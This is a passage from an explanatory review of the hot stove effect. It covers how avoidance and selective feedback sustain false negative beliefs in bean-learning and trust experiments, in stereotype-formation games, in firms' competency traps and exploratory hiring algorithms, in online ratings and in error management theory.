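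Players could have done worse on good beans because bad experiences are more memorable. To test this, Fazio and colleagues had 208 students play for points and told half of them how each rejected bean would have affected their score. Students who saw results only for the beans they accepted did much worse on good beans than on bad ones, while those who saw results for every bean showed no gap. If the gap came from paying more attention to losses, it should have remained in both groups. Whether the instructions described the goal as winning points or as not losing them also made no difference.

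Full feedback did not make players noticeably better overall at telling good beans from bad, but it did change which mistakes they made. Players with selective feedback rejected good beans more often than they accepted bad ones, whereas players with full feedback made both mistakes about equally often.

Full feedback did not remove the players' pessimism about beans they had never seen. When a new bean lay exactly halfway between known good and known bad ones, players called it bad about 57 percent of the time, and Fazio and colleagues found no sign that full feedback changed this tendency. Selective feedback explains why players misjudged beans they had seen, but it can't fully explain why they distrusted new ones.

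A simulation separates the two biases further. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) trained a small neural network on the same beans. With full feedback, it made no errors. When it received feedback only on the beans it ate, it correctly classified nearly all the bad beans but only 70 percent of the good ones. It also classified too many new beans as bad, but no more than its errors on familiar beans would predict. People did so more than their errors would predict, which suggests that they were already inclined, before the game, to give more weight to a resemblance to something bad than to something good.

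### Getting players to eat more beans

If avoidance preserves false beliefs, people who try more beans should hold fewer false beliefs. Fazio and colleagues tested this with 130 students who solved pencil mazes before and during the game. One group guided animals toward food and played to gain points, while the other guided animals away from predators and played to avoid losing points. The first group accepted 69 percent of beans and the second 56 percent, and the gap between good and bad beans was smaller in the first group.

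Another 137 students played with unequal stakes. When good beans added 10 points and bad ones subtracted 2, players accepted 73 percent of the beans. When good beans added 2 and bad ones subtracted 10, they accepted 63 percent and had a larger gap. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the mazes, because a loss of 10 may also be easier to remember than a loss of 2.

A final experiment planted false beliefs directly. Before the game, 75 students read handwritten notes, supposedly from successful earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes praised these beans and others warned against them, and each note was true for some readers and false for others. Students who were falsely told the beans were good tried them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students who had been correctly warned. Students who were falsely warned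 mostly avoided the beans for all 15 encounters and did far worse on them in the final test than any other group.

This is the most direct demonstration that a false negative belief outlasts a false positive one, but the warning had to be persuasive. In an earlier version with a milder note and no second player to confirm it, the tip had no overall effect, although about half of the participants acted on it and showed the same pattern. In the final experiment, the tip still predicted students' test answers after Fazio and colleagues accounted for how often each student had eaten the beans, so some students seem to have repeated the warning regardless of their experience.

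Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007), in *Attitude learning through exploration*, gave 90 students more general advice. Half read that most beans were good and that they should eat when in doubt, and the other half read the opposite. The advice made little reliable difference, because many students ignored it. Those who followed the advice to eat a lot learned good and bad beans equally well, but they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't follow it.

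Eiser and colleagues also asked players to rate their own strategies. Players who had eaten more bad beans rated their strategies lower, but the number of good beans eaten made no difference. Players who followed the advice to eat few beans were especially satisfied. They had avoided most of the losses and could not see the gains they had missed.

### Trusting strangers

Economists measure trust with a game between two anonymous people. In one version, the first player receives \$10 and can keep it or send it to the second. If she sends it, the experimenter increases it to \$40, and the second player either keeps everything or gives half back. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues report in *Trust as a personal resource* that about three-quarters of second players give half back, and that people underestimate this figure by about 20 to 30 percent. In 51 seminars with senior managers of an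 international bank, every group's estimate was at least 15 percent too low.

At the true rate of sharing, sending the money returns \$15 on average. A first player who believes only half of people share would expect \$10 back, the same as she gets by keeping the money. Typical underestimates therefore bring many people close to the point where trusting no longer seems worthwhile.

In their 2010 paper *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether one-sided feedback keeps people this pessimistic. Participants watched short videos of 56 strangers and decided whether to trust each one in the game. One group never learned what the strangers did, a second learned only what the strangers they trusted did, and a third learned what every stranger did. All three groups started out too pessimistic, and only the group with full feedback became more accurate. Fetchenhauer and Dunning reported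 in their abstract that this group ended up less cynical than the other two, while Fetchenhauer and colleagues wrote in their later account that the bias vanished.

The experiment shows that selective feedback failed to correct participants' distrust. It can't show how that distrust arose, because participants underestimated other people before they received any feedback. The failure is harder to explain than the simplest form of the hot stove effect, because each video showed a different person and distrusting one stranger did not prevent a participant from learning about the next.

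Suppose a participant trusts 28 of the 56 strangers and 21 of those 28 share. If she assumes that the people she rejected would have shared just as often, her estimate is 75 percent, which is correct. If she assumes that they all would have kept the money, her estimate is 21 out of 56, or about 38 percent. Unless she trusts very few people, the results she sees are good enough for her to correct her expectations, so her final estimate depends on what she assumes about the results she does not see.

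Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found in *Constructivist Coding* that people seem to fill in missing results from their general knowledge of a task, rather than remembering only the outcomes they observed. In their experiments, people who learned from selective feedback did not make worse decisions. Filling in the gaps works well if a person's expectations are about right, but a participant who expects strangers to cheat will count every stranger she turned away as another cheat.

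Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* summarizes a rival explanation of distrust, that people have a built-in tendency to err on the side of safety because misplaced trust can be harmful. In the \$10 game, however, the two mistakes cost the same, because a player loses \$10 by trusting a cheat and misses an extra \$10 by refusing someone who would have shared. Participants also underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were when Fetchenhauer and Dunning paid for accurate estimates. A general habit of caution could explain why people come to the laboratory pessimistic, but not why they become less so when they learn about the people they turned away.

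Outside the laboratory, distrust can also lead to bad treatment that seems to confirm it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe work by Stavrova and others, who followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years and found that cynicism and being treated disrespectfully each led to more of the other. A cynical person in this position gets plenty of feedback, but it is negative partly because of how she behaves, so telling her about the people she avoided would solve only part of the problem.

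### People one can avoid and people one can't

Denrell applied the hot stove effect to personal impressions in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). In his model, people are more likely to meet someone again if they liked that person before, so a bad first impression of an acquaintance tends to last. A bad first impression of an office neighbor gets corrected because the two keep meeting anyway. Over time, people end up with better opinions of those they can't avoid, such as neighbors, colleagues and members of their own group, than of others, even if everyone is equally likable.

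This explains why people often think less of other groups without assuming that they want to. But people may also favor their own group out of loyalty and like familiar faces simply because they are familiar. Real groups differ in all these ways at once, so later experimenters invented groups that no participant could belong to or have heard of.

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) introduced online participants to the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis, four groups living in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, participants sought one person's help with a small business and earned a cent if that person helped. Some participants chose which group the person came from, while others were given ten people from each group in random order. In the main conditions, members of every group helped 90 percent of the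 time. After the last round, all participants estimated how often each group would help.

The first experiment had 399 participants across eight conditions, and the second had 2,005 across four. The second also included people who watched a replay of someone else's choices, with the results in either their original order or a shuffled one. The table gives average estimates, with each participant's four groups ranked before averaging.

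| Experiment | How participants met the groups | First group | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own choice | 86% | 67% | 57% | 42% |
| 1 | Random | 93% | 88% | 83% | 76% |
| 2 | Own choice | 84% | 72% | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | Replay, original results | 89% | 75% | 65% | 54% |
| 2 | Replay, shuffled results | 91% | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| 2 | Random | 90% | 84% | 77% | 68% |

Participants who chose for themselves met their favorite group 20 to 22 times on average and their least favorite only five or six times. They judged the favorite fairly accurately and the others much too harshly.

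The first and fourth groups also differed in the random conditions, by 17 points in one experiment and 22 in the other. Chance could produce gaps of this size, since after ten meetings with each of four equally helpful groups, the luckiest and unluckiest groups differ by about 18 points on average. The effect of choosing is therefore the extra spread beyond that in the random conditions. This was large in the first experiment (1.14 standard deviations) and much smaller in the second (0.43). If scores are roughly normal, a randomly picked chooser saw bigger differences between the groups than a randomly picked non-chooser about 80 percent of the time in the first experiment and 62 percent in the second. The second estimate is more reliable because that experiment had about 500 people per condition, while the first had about 50.

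People who watched a replay with the original results saw slightly larger differences between the groups than the people who had made the choices did. So the lopsided sample is enough to produce the bias, without a feeling of being in control or a wish to justify one's own decisions.

### Early success without early burns

The shuffled replay helps show how much of this bias is a hot stove effect. In the original results, a group that failed early was likely to get fewer tries afterward. Shuffling broke this link, so the group viewers saw least was no longer especially likely to have started badly. About 70 percent of the extra spread remained, so most of it must come from how seldom viewers saw some groups, whether or not those groups had failed.

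A simulated learner in the same study shows how this can happen without any bad experience. It starts by estimating that each group has a 50 percent chance of helping. In each round it draws a plausible value for every group from its current beliefs and picks the group with the highest draw. If its first partner helps, its estimate for that group rises to 67 percent, and after a second success to 75 percent. It then picks that group more often. Its estimates for groups it has not tried stay at 50 percent, 40 points below the true rate.

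In these experiments, a success with one group can be enough to keep the learner from finding out about the rest, whereas the hot stove effect starts with a failure that leads the learner to drop a group. Familiarity could have the same effect as a success, because people may simply prefer a group they have seen more often. The experiments don't fully separate that preference from a low starting expectation.

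These false beliefs don't hurt the chooser, since the favorite group is as good as any other, but people in the other three groups get fewer chances. When Bai, Fiske and Griffiths gave the groups different success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, participants tended to find the best group and judged the groups more accurately than when all four were equally good.

### Sorting groups into jobs

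Real stereotypes usually mix good and bad traits. People may see one group as able but cold and another as friendly but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) asked whether such mixed stereotypes could arise from the same process. They turned Toma City into a hiring game, which researchers have since given to language models as well.

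The mayor asks the participant to recommend members of the four groups for 20 kinds of job, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and garbage collector, which differ in status and in how much trust they require. Every group succeeds equally often at every job. In the simulated version of the game, in which agents make 40 choices, 90% of hires succeed. A participant whose Reku custodian succeeds may then recommend Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers too, because those jobs seem similar. If Tufas happen to do well as lawyers, she may keep recommending them for that kind of work. Equally able groups then end up in different jobs, and she may conclude from this that Tufas are clever and Rekus are not.

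Among 1,310 participants, those who made their own recommendations spread the groups much less evenly than those who watched the mayor choose at random. They also rated the groups as further apart in trustworthiness and competence. The difference in ratings was 0.34 on the study's measure of distance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.60, so its size is quite uncertain. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.008, although the paper reports one below 0.001. The pattern of one group per type of job also fits some participants much better than others.

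Another experiment, with 807 people, tested three ways of getting them to explore more. One was a bonus for diverse hiring, another was a lower success rate for every group, and the third was travel restrictions that made two of the groups unavailable most of the time. The table shows how each changed the results compared with the ordinary game.

| Change to the game | Evenness of hiring | Distance between group ratings |
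|---|---|---|
| Bonus for diverse hiring | +0.39 | -0.34 |
| Lower success rate | +0.40 | -0.69 |
| Groups often unavailable | +0.32 | -0.29 |

All three changes worked. The result for the lower success rate fits the idea that early success keeps people choosing the same group. When the first hire is less likely to succeed, people have less reason to stay with that group and more reason to try another. If participants had been sorting the groups mainly because of early failures, more failures would probably have made the sorting worse.

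But the lower success rate reduced the distance between group ratings about twice as much as the bonus did, even though the two evened out hiring by about the same amount. More exploration can't easily explain that difference. Someone who assumes that an untried group succeeds half the time underestimates it by 40 points when the true rate is 90 percent, but by only 10 points when it is 60 percent. She would therefore see smaller differences between the groups in a harder game even if she explored no more.

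## Firms, hiring and product ratings

In the Toma City games, the same participant made each choice, saw the result and formed an opinion. In a company, different people often do these things. A recruiter picks an applicant, a manager in another department sees how the new employee does, and someone else writes the lesson into a hiring rule. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, note that organizations store their lessons in rules and stories, and that people shape the stories to claim credit or avoid blame. A rule against some supplier or market can therefore outlast everyone who remembers the bad result behind it. But an organization can also learn from more than one person's experience by pooling the results of many branches and watching its competitors.

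### The competency trap

A firm is in a competency trap when its skill with an inferior method keeps it from getting enough practice with a better one. The old method brings good results, so the firm keeps using it and gets better at it, which makes the unfamiliar method look even worse by comparison. The term goes back to work by March and his colleagues in the 1980s, including Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988).

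Suppose a firm's old method earns 10 a month. A new one earns 4 in its first month and 2 more with each month of practice, until it reaches 14. If the firm switches, its total earnings fall as much as 12 behind what the old method would have earned, and they move ahead only in the eighth month. If the firm first practices the old method until that method earns 12 a month, switching takes 15 months to break even. Levinthal and March cite Ford, which became very efficient at making the Model T and then had to close its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A.

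Unlike the hot stove effect, the competency trap doesn't require bad luck. Suppose the firm tests the new method for a month in ten branches. If the problem were noisy results, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out across the branches, and the firm would learn what the method is worth. Here every branch earns 4, which accurately reflects its present skill but not the 14 it could earn by the sixth month. Watching other beginners wouldn't help either, because the firm would need to see a competitor that already had several months of practice.

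In both cases, the firm stops gathering the evidence that would change its mind. The Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know* makes this point about how companies choose between developing new products themselves, developing them jointly and licensing them. Companies tend to repeat whichever route suits their existing abilities, so their long experience teaches them little about the others.

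Levinthal and March also describe the opposite problem, the failure trap, in which a firm drops one new idea after another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones do poorly until people have practiced them. Firms are also slow to lower their targets, so each new idea disappoints. Giving up early therefore doesn't always make a firm conservative. A firm with no established method to return to may keep experimenting without becoming good at anything.

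### Planning ahead

Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, found that even a rational learner who plans ahead and explores optimally has the bias behind the competency trap. Given two options with the same expected value, she learns to prefer the one that starts well and declines over the one that starts badly and improves.

Suppose a technology has an early stage and a late stage of five rounds each. In each stage it either gains 1 per round or loses 1 per round, and the four combinations are equally common. The learner knows this and can stop at any time. She continues if the first round is a gain. After a loss, she can expect four more losses before the late stage begins. The late stage is worth 2 on average, because half the time it brings five gains and half the time she loses 1 and quits. If she continued, she would therefore lose 2 on average, so she stops.

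She uses a declining technology for six rounds and an improving one for only one, though either would total 0 over all ten rounds. She can leave the declining technology once its results turn bad, but she can't find out whether a bad one will improve without taking the losses from the rest of its early stage.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell applies the argument to Kodak, the usual example of the competency trap. Kodak invented a digital camera in 1975 but kept most of its investment in film, partly because it lost money on every digital camera it sold. It went bankrupt in 2012. Denrell points out that Kodak's managers did look ahead. In 1981 they estimated, fairly accurately, that they had about ten years before digital cameras took over. He also asks about the rarely studied firms that may have ruined themselves by investing in digital cameras too early.

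Denrell's conclusion that no firm should try to avoid this trap is too strong as a general rule. In the example above, the learner should continue through a bad start if the late stage lasts more than nine rounds. Kodak's forecast also partly weakens his defense of the company, because a firm that expects its old business to fade has more reason to accept losses in the new one.

### Staying too long or leaving too soon

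A firm can lose money by staying with a poor option or by dropping a good one. *Cautious Exploitation* reports simulations in which firms chose among 100 options in each of 100 periods, each option having a fixed probability of success. The most successful firms changed their beliefs slowly and always picked the option they currently believed was best. They earned about 21 percent less than a firm that picked the actual best option every time, while firms that learned very fast earned about 32 percent less.

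These slow learners typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 options, and they were more likely than others to get stuck with a mediocre one. They did well because they almost never dropped a very good option once they had it. Slow learning combined with a lot of random exploration produced the worst result, a shortfall of about 44 percent.

When every result showed an option's exact value, some deliberate exploration was best, because bad luck could no longer make a firm abandon a good option. The hot stove effect is thus a greater danger than too little search only when results are noisy. But the simulations did not let options improve with practice, so they don't show how a cautious firm would cope with a competency trap.

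### Executives who have been through a crisis

The best-known field evidence for a hot stove effect in firms comes from executives' careers. Dittmar and Duchin (2016), in *Looking in the Rearview Mirror*, followed the employment histories of over 9,000 managers. Some had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. When these managers became chief executives, their firms had less debt, held more cash and invested less than other firms.

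A simple comparison could reverse cause and effect, because the board of a troubled company may look for a cautious chief executive. Dittmar and Duchin therefore used changes of chief executive that had outside causes. They also used managers' experiences at other firms or in more junior jobs, where the managers were less likely to have caused the trouble.

*Hot Stove Effect* presents the result as an example of the effect, and it fits, since these executives had a bad experience with financial risk and then took less of it. But the pattern alone doesn't show that they underestimated the returns from debt or investment. An executive who has seen a bankruptcy may judge the odds correctly and be more eager to avoid another, or may have learned about real dangers that other executives overlook. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the returns the executives expected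 with the actual results.

Dittmar and Duchin found stronger effects for more recent experiences and for those from important periods in a manager's career. A belief that lasts only because nothing contradicts it should not fade with time alone, so the weaker effect of older experiences suggests that executives forget or learn from other sources. They can easily see, for example, how other companies do with more debt. The effects were also stronger in poorly governed firms, perhaps because strong boards sometimes make chief executives take risks they would otherwise avoid.

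### Do struggling firms want more risk?

Risk and return often have a U-shaped relationship across firms, with low-return and high-return firms taking more risks than those in between. Researchers have usually explained this by changes in managers' preferences. In the version that Levinthal and March summarize, managers who fall short of a target take more risks to reach it, until they worry about survival and become very cautious. Managers well above their target also take more risks.

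Denrell (2008), in *Organizational risk taking*, showed that the U shape can arise without any change in preferences, if firms simply avoid activities that did badly in the past. Suppose a safe business always earns 0, and a risky one earns +10 or -10. Firms that gain 10 all stay in the risky business, while half of those that lose 10 switch to the safe one. Each year, one in ten firms in the safe business tries the risky one.

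| This year's return | Share of firms in the risky business next year |
|---|---|
| -10 | 50% |
| 0 | 10% |
| +10 | 100% |

Losses drove half of the firms out of the risky business, though the first two rows might seem to show that losses make managers reckless. The other half were still in it because only a firm already taking risks can lose 10. The volunteers in the restless bandit experiments showed the same order after wins, losses and safe choices.

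Denrell reports that other predictions of his model also fit data on firms, so avoidance could be enough to explain the pattern, though preferences might also change. Miller and Chen (2004), in *Variable organizational risk preferences*, had tested the rival account and found that the factors affecting risk, and the strength of their effects, varied with firms' performance, but the direction of the effects did not. It is hard to tell which explanation accounts for such differences, because firms with different results have usually been in different businesses. A sharper test would follow firms that have a bad year in a safe business. If falling short makes managers want risk, these firms should move toward riskier activities. If firms only avoid what went badly, they should leave the safe business but have no particular reason to prefer a risky one.

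### Hiring with a bonus for uncertainty

A firm that never interviews a certain kind of applicant can't discover that it has misjudged them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) treat this as a bandit problem and compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picks the applicants with the best estimated chance of being hired, as most hiring software does. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, like the UCB1 rule, so if two applicants have the same estimate, it ranks the one with the less certain estimate higher.

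Suppose a firm has interviewed 500 applicants from familiar colleges and hired 100, a rate of 20 percent. It has interviewed ten from other colleges and hired one. An algorithm that chooses the group with the higher estimated hiring rate will keep choosing the first. If it adds a bonus of two standard errors to each estimate, the first group scores about 24 percent and the second 29 percent, so the algorithm interviews more of the second. If the firm interviews 40 more of these applicants and hires only four, the second group's score falls below 19 percent and the algorithm goes back to the familiar colleges. If it hires ten of the 40, the second group has the higher hiring rate even without the bonus.

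Li and colleagues applied the two algorithms to records from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The table compares the algorithms with the company's own recruiters.

| Who picks the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Best-estimate algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
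| Algorithm with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at finding people whom the company would hire. Compared with the best-estimate algorithm, the bonus lowered the estimated hire rate by five percentage points, an immediate loss from exploring, but gave Black and Hispanic applicants nearly six times the share of interviews, though diversity was not part of the algorithm's goal. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, these applicants still got a larger share of interviews than under human recruiters.

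Nobody knows how the applicants the company turned away would have done. Li and colleagues dealt with this problem in three ways. First, they looked only at people the company had interviewed, and found that those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores.

They then estimated the results for all applicants by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled people the company usually rejected. For example, if recruiters interviewed one in five applicants with a certain kind of resume, each of those interviewees counted as five. The hire rates in the table come from this method, which assumes that recruiters knew nothing important that is missing from the records. That is plausible here, since recruiters saw largely the same resumes and did not meet applicants before deciding whom to interview.

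The third check relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. The applicants whom strict screeners let through did no better than those whom lenient ones let through, so the screeners don't seem to have been especially good at spotting talent. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener, those with high scores from the bonus algorithm did better and were more often Black or Hispanic.

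These checks are strong evidence that the recruiters were overlooking good applicants, but weaker evidence about the long-term value of exploring. Li and colleagues could update an algorithm only with applicants who had been interviewed, so the bonus algorithm learned nothing when it picked someone the recruiters had rejected. The records therefore probably understate how much a company using the algorithm would learn from exploration. The weighting method also works poorly for the kinds of applicants recruiters almost never interviewed, and an uncertainty bonus favors these applicants. A trial in which the algorithm decided who got an interview would avoid both problems.

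Getting hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the company decides whom to hire. If its interviewers are prejudiced, an algorithm trained to predict their decisions will partly learn their prejudice. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small group of employees. These agreed better with the algorithms' scores than with the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

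The company may have had too little experience with some applicants, like the participants in the laboratory hiring games who stayed with whichever group succeeded first. These results don't show that bad early hires had discouraged it from hiring them. The uncertainty bonus helps in either case.

### Ratings by a crowd

On a ratings website, a bad dinner like the one in the restaurant example can keep away people who have never been to the restaurant, as well as the diner who had it. Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect, in a chapter of the same name. It arises when products with high average ratings attract more new ratings than products with low averages. The new ratings then correct averages that are too high faster than averages that are too low.

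The two-period formula gives a rough idea of the size of this bias. Suppose many restaurants are equally good, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star. Each restaurant first gets four ratings. It then gets 100 more if the average of those four is above its true quality, but only ten more if the average is below. Restaurants with a lucky start end up rated 0.02 stars too high on average, and those with an unlucky start 0.11 stars too low. A customer who sorts by rating will see the lucky restaurants first, though they are no better than the others.

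Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues (2018) examined more than 80 million ratings in a *Psychological Science* study and found that items with high averages tend to attract more new ratings. In their simulations, the resulting bias was strongest for items with few ratings, which therefore ranked lower than their quality deserved. The 2023 chapter extends the tests to more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps, and adds an online experiment.

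The website data are better evidence for the first step of the argument than for the second. Researchers can count a product's new ratings, but they have no measure of its true quality that is independent of people's opinions. A product may also attract more ratings because it is better. Experiments help here because researchers can set or measure quality themselves.

Other factors push ratings up. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, note that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience. Suppose four out of five buyers are satisfied and would give five stars, while the rest would give one. The true average is 4.2. If 60 percent of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 30 percent of dissatisfied ones do, the posted average is about 4.6. This inflation is larger than the bias in the restaurant example, but it applies to lucky and unlucky products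 alike, so unlucky products can still rank too low even when ratings are too high overall.

People also copy each other's ratings. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave some comments on a news website an extra vote up or down. According to the summary by Safari Books Online, a false vote up raised a comment's final score by 25 percent, while later voters canceled out the false votes down. This is the reverse of the hot stove effect, because the favorable errors lasted.

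The two findings are compatible if readers still saw a comment after it had received one vote down. The collective hot stove effect depends on low ratings putting off the people who could correct them. It should be strongest where customers sort by rating and have to pay before they can judge, as with restaurants, and weaker where they see the low-rated items anyway. But more ratings may not remove the effect of copying. In *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis question earlier work suggesting that ratings correct themselves once enough people have voted. In their model, the posted average influences some people more than others.

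### Learning from the survivors

In the cases above, learning from experience mostly made risky options look worse than they are. Firms that learn from other firms can instead overrate them. Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that this happens because managers mostly study firms that still exist. Risky practices produce both great successes and failures, and the failures tend to disappear from view.

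Suppose 100 firms adopt a safe practice and each earns 5. Another 100 adopt a risky practice. Half of them earn 20, and the other half lose 20 and close. The risky practice earns 0 on average, but an observer who sees only the surviving firms will think it earns 20. To rank the two practices correctly, she would have to hear about more than 60 percent of the failures.

Levinthal and March describe a similar bias inside firms. Companies promote successful people, some of whom were merely lucky. Those who reach the top have had better results than they should expect in the future, and they tend to underestimate risk and overestimate their own control. People also retell stories of successful projects more often than stories of failed ones. So many people in a boardroom may be too confident because of their careers, though a past crisis may have made a few more cautious.

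Whether a firm overvalues or undervalues a risky practice depends first on whose results it learns from. A firm that has never tried the practice has only other firms' results to go by, and these probably make risk look too attractive. Once it tries the practice, it sees its own failures as well as its successes, and a bad start can lead it to give up. The same firm might therefore adopt a fashionable practice too readily and drop it too soon.

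It also matters whether failure destroys the learner. Suppose the learners in the coin-toss example, who won or lost 10 on each try, are firms, and some losses force them to close. The table shows the average belief of the surviving firms after two rounds.

| Share of losses that close the firm | Average belief of surviving firms |
|---|---|
| 0% | -2.5 |
| 25% | -1.5 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | +2.9 |
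| 100% | +10 |

The option's true average payoff is 0 before counting the cost of closing. If firms usually survive a loss, the pessimistic ones stay in business and lower the average estimate. If a loss usually destroys the firm, most of the remaining firms have had only good results.

The optimism does not last within one generation of firms unless every loss forces a firm to close. Any firm that keeps taking the gamble will eventually close or fall behind and stop taking it, so nearly all the survivors end up pessimistic. But new firms keep entering most industries, and they learn first from the firms that are currently doing well.

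## Whether learned avoidance tracks danger

The hot stove effect makes learners avoid options that have disappointed them, and these are often not the options that could harm them most. The effect can still look like an error on the safe side, because some of the avoided options really are dangerous and missing a good one may matter very little, as when a diner gives up a decent restaurant after one bad dinner.

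### Three kinds of caution

Three hikers might leave the same mushroom on the ground for different reasons. The first thinks it is probably poisonous, which is a pessimistic belief. The second thinks it is almost certainly edible but won't risk her life for a snack, which is a cautious decision rule. The third got a stomach ache from a similar mushroom years ago and has avoided that kind since, which is learned avoidance.

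All three hikers would look cautious to an observer, but they would behave differently in other situations. If a guide offered a reliable antidote, the hiker with the cautious rule would eat the mushroom, because she was worried only about dying. The hiker who once had a stomach ache might pick a much deadlier kind that had never made her ill. Learned avoidance usually works through a pessimistic belief, but the learner becomes pessimistic about whatever has gone badly for her, however mild the harm.

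### Avoiding the costlier mistake

The best argument for leaning toward avoidance is that the two possible mistakes often have very different costs. Suppose that trying an option brings a gain of $G$ if it is safe and a loss of $L$ if it is dangerous, while declining brings nothing. If the chance of danger is $p$, trying is worth $(1-p)G-pL$ on average, so a person should decline when

$$pL>(1-p)G,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

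If a safe option gains 1 point and a dangerous one loses 1,000, avoiding an option is justified whenever its chance of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,001. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 such options are dangerous and nobody can tell which. A person who tries them all makes 20 mistakes, losing 20,000 points and gaining 9,980. If she declines them all, she makes 9,980 mistakes but loses nothing. *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) points out that managing errors this way increases their total number while keeping the net loss from them low.

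Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same reasoning to the body's defenses, such as coughing, vomiting and anxiety. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because one that misses a fire could kill them. In his main example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. Nesse concludes that 99 percent of its escapes will be false alarms. This is correct for noises that only just justify running, but the share is lower for noises that are more likely to be lions. He adds that an animal with better information can have fewer false alarms and be just as safe.

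According to error management theory, natural selection has built biases of this kind into the human mind. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, give the example of an animal that sees a long, thin shape in a place where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. If overlooking a snake is 50 times as harmful as retreating needlessly, the animal should retreat even when the shape is over five times as typical of sticks as of snakes, which leaves only about a 2 percent chance that it is a snake. If overlooking a snake is no more harmful than retreating needlessly, the animal should wait for strong evidence of a snake before it retreats.

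Under the theory, the better mistake is the less harmful one, which is sometimes being too bold. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a model in which overconfidence spreads through a population because the prize is large compared with the losses from a fight. It also cites the life–dinner principle, biologists' name for the idea that an animal does better to miss a meal than to lose its life. Yet small birds take more risks to find food as evening approaches, even if they have learned nothing new about predators that day, because a bird that hasn't eaten enough may not survive the night.

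### Cautious acts without false beliefs

These arguments justify acting cautiously, but a person can do that while believing the truth. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) objected that writers on error management had confused biased behavior with biased belief, meaning belief that departs systematically from what Bayes' rule supports. An animal that runs whenever there is a 2 percent chance of a lion could know that there is almost never a lion. Under the standard theory of rational choice, it should run even if it judges the odds correctly, so its running is not evidence that it overestimates the danger.

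McKay and Efferson also calculated how likely a person must think danger is before she should take precautions. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should take them once danger is more likely than not. If ignoring a real danger is five times as bad as taking a needless precaution, a 17 percent chance is enough, and if it is 20 times as bad, about 5 percent is enough. Most of this drop comes with the first modest difference in harm, so a person can strongly favor precaution without holding a false belief or facing enormous stakes.

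An observer who sees someone become more careful therefore can't tell why. The person may think that danger is more likely, that the harm would be worse, or that she is now in the kind of situation where one mistake does more harm than the other. Experiments can leave the same doubt. McKay and Efferson discuss a study by Wilke and Barrett in which people predicted hits and misses in a sequence and guessed as if they expected streaks. The sequence was like a series of fair coin tosses, so every way of guessing earned the same on average, and people with accurate beliefs could have made the same guesses.

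Experimenters have to reward accuracy to distinguish a false belief from a cautious rule. In the trust experiments, participants underestimated strangers' trustworthiness even when accurate estimates earned them money, so they weren't just following a cautious rule.

A false belief can also lead to a wrong choice when the decision rule already accounts for the stakes. Overestimating the chance of a large loss then counts the danger twice, once in the rule and once in the belief. Suppose an option brings a gain of 1 or a loss of 1,000, and the chance of the loss is 1 in 2,000. Trying it is worth about 0.5 on average. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 400 calculates that it is worth about -1.5 and declines.

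Johnson and colleagues reply that people can't accurately track probabilities and losses, and that calculating with them takes time and introduces further errors. Natural selection may have favored a false belief because it was quicker to use, took the brain less effort, or required only a small change from what had already evolved. McKay and Efferson accept that a false belief could be useful if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. They regard this as the theory's only new claim, and they ask its defenders to explain what prevents accurate beliefs.

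On either view, a false belief helps only if it makes the worse mistake less likely. Natural selection can produce such a bias, because animals that made the worse mistake left fewer descendants. Fox (2024) proposes that people can also acquire it during their lives, by adjusting how much evidence they require based on what experience and their culture have taught them about how bad each error is. Neither process explains a hot stove learner's pessimism, which comes from the payoffs she happened to get first.

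### When both mistakes cost the same

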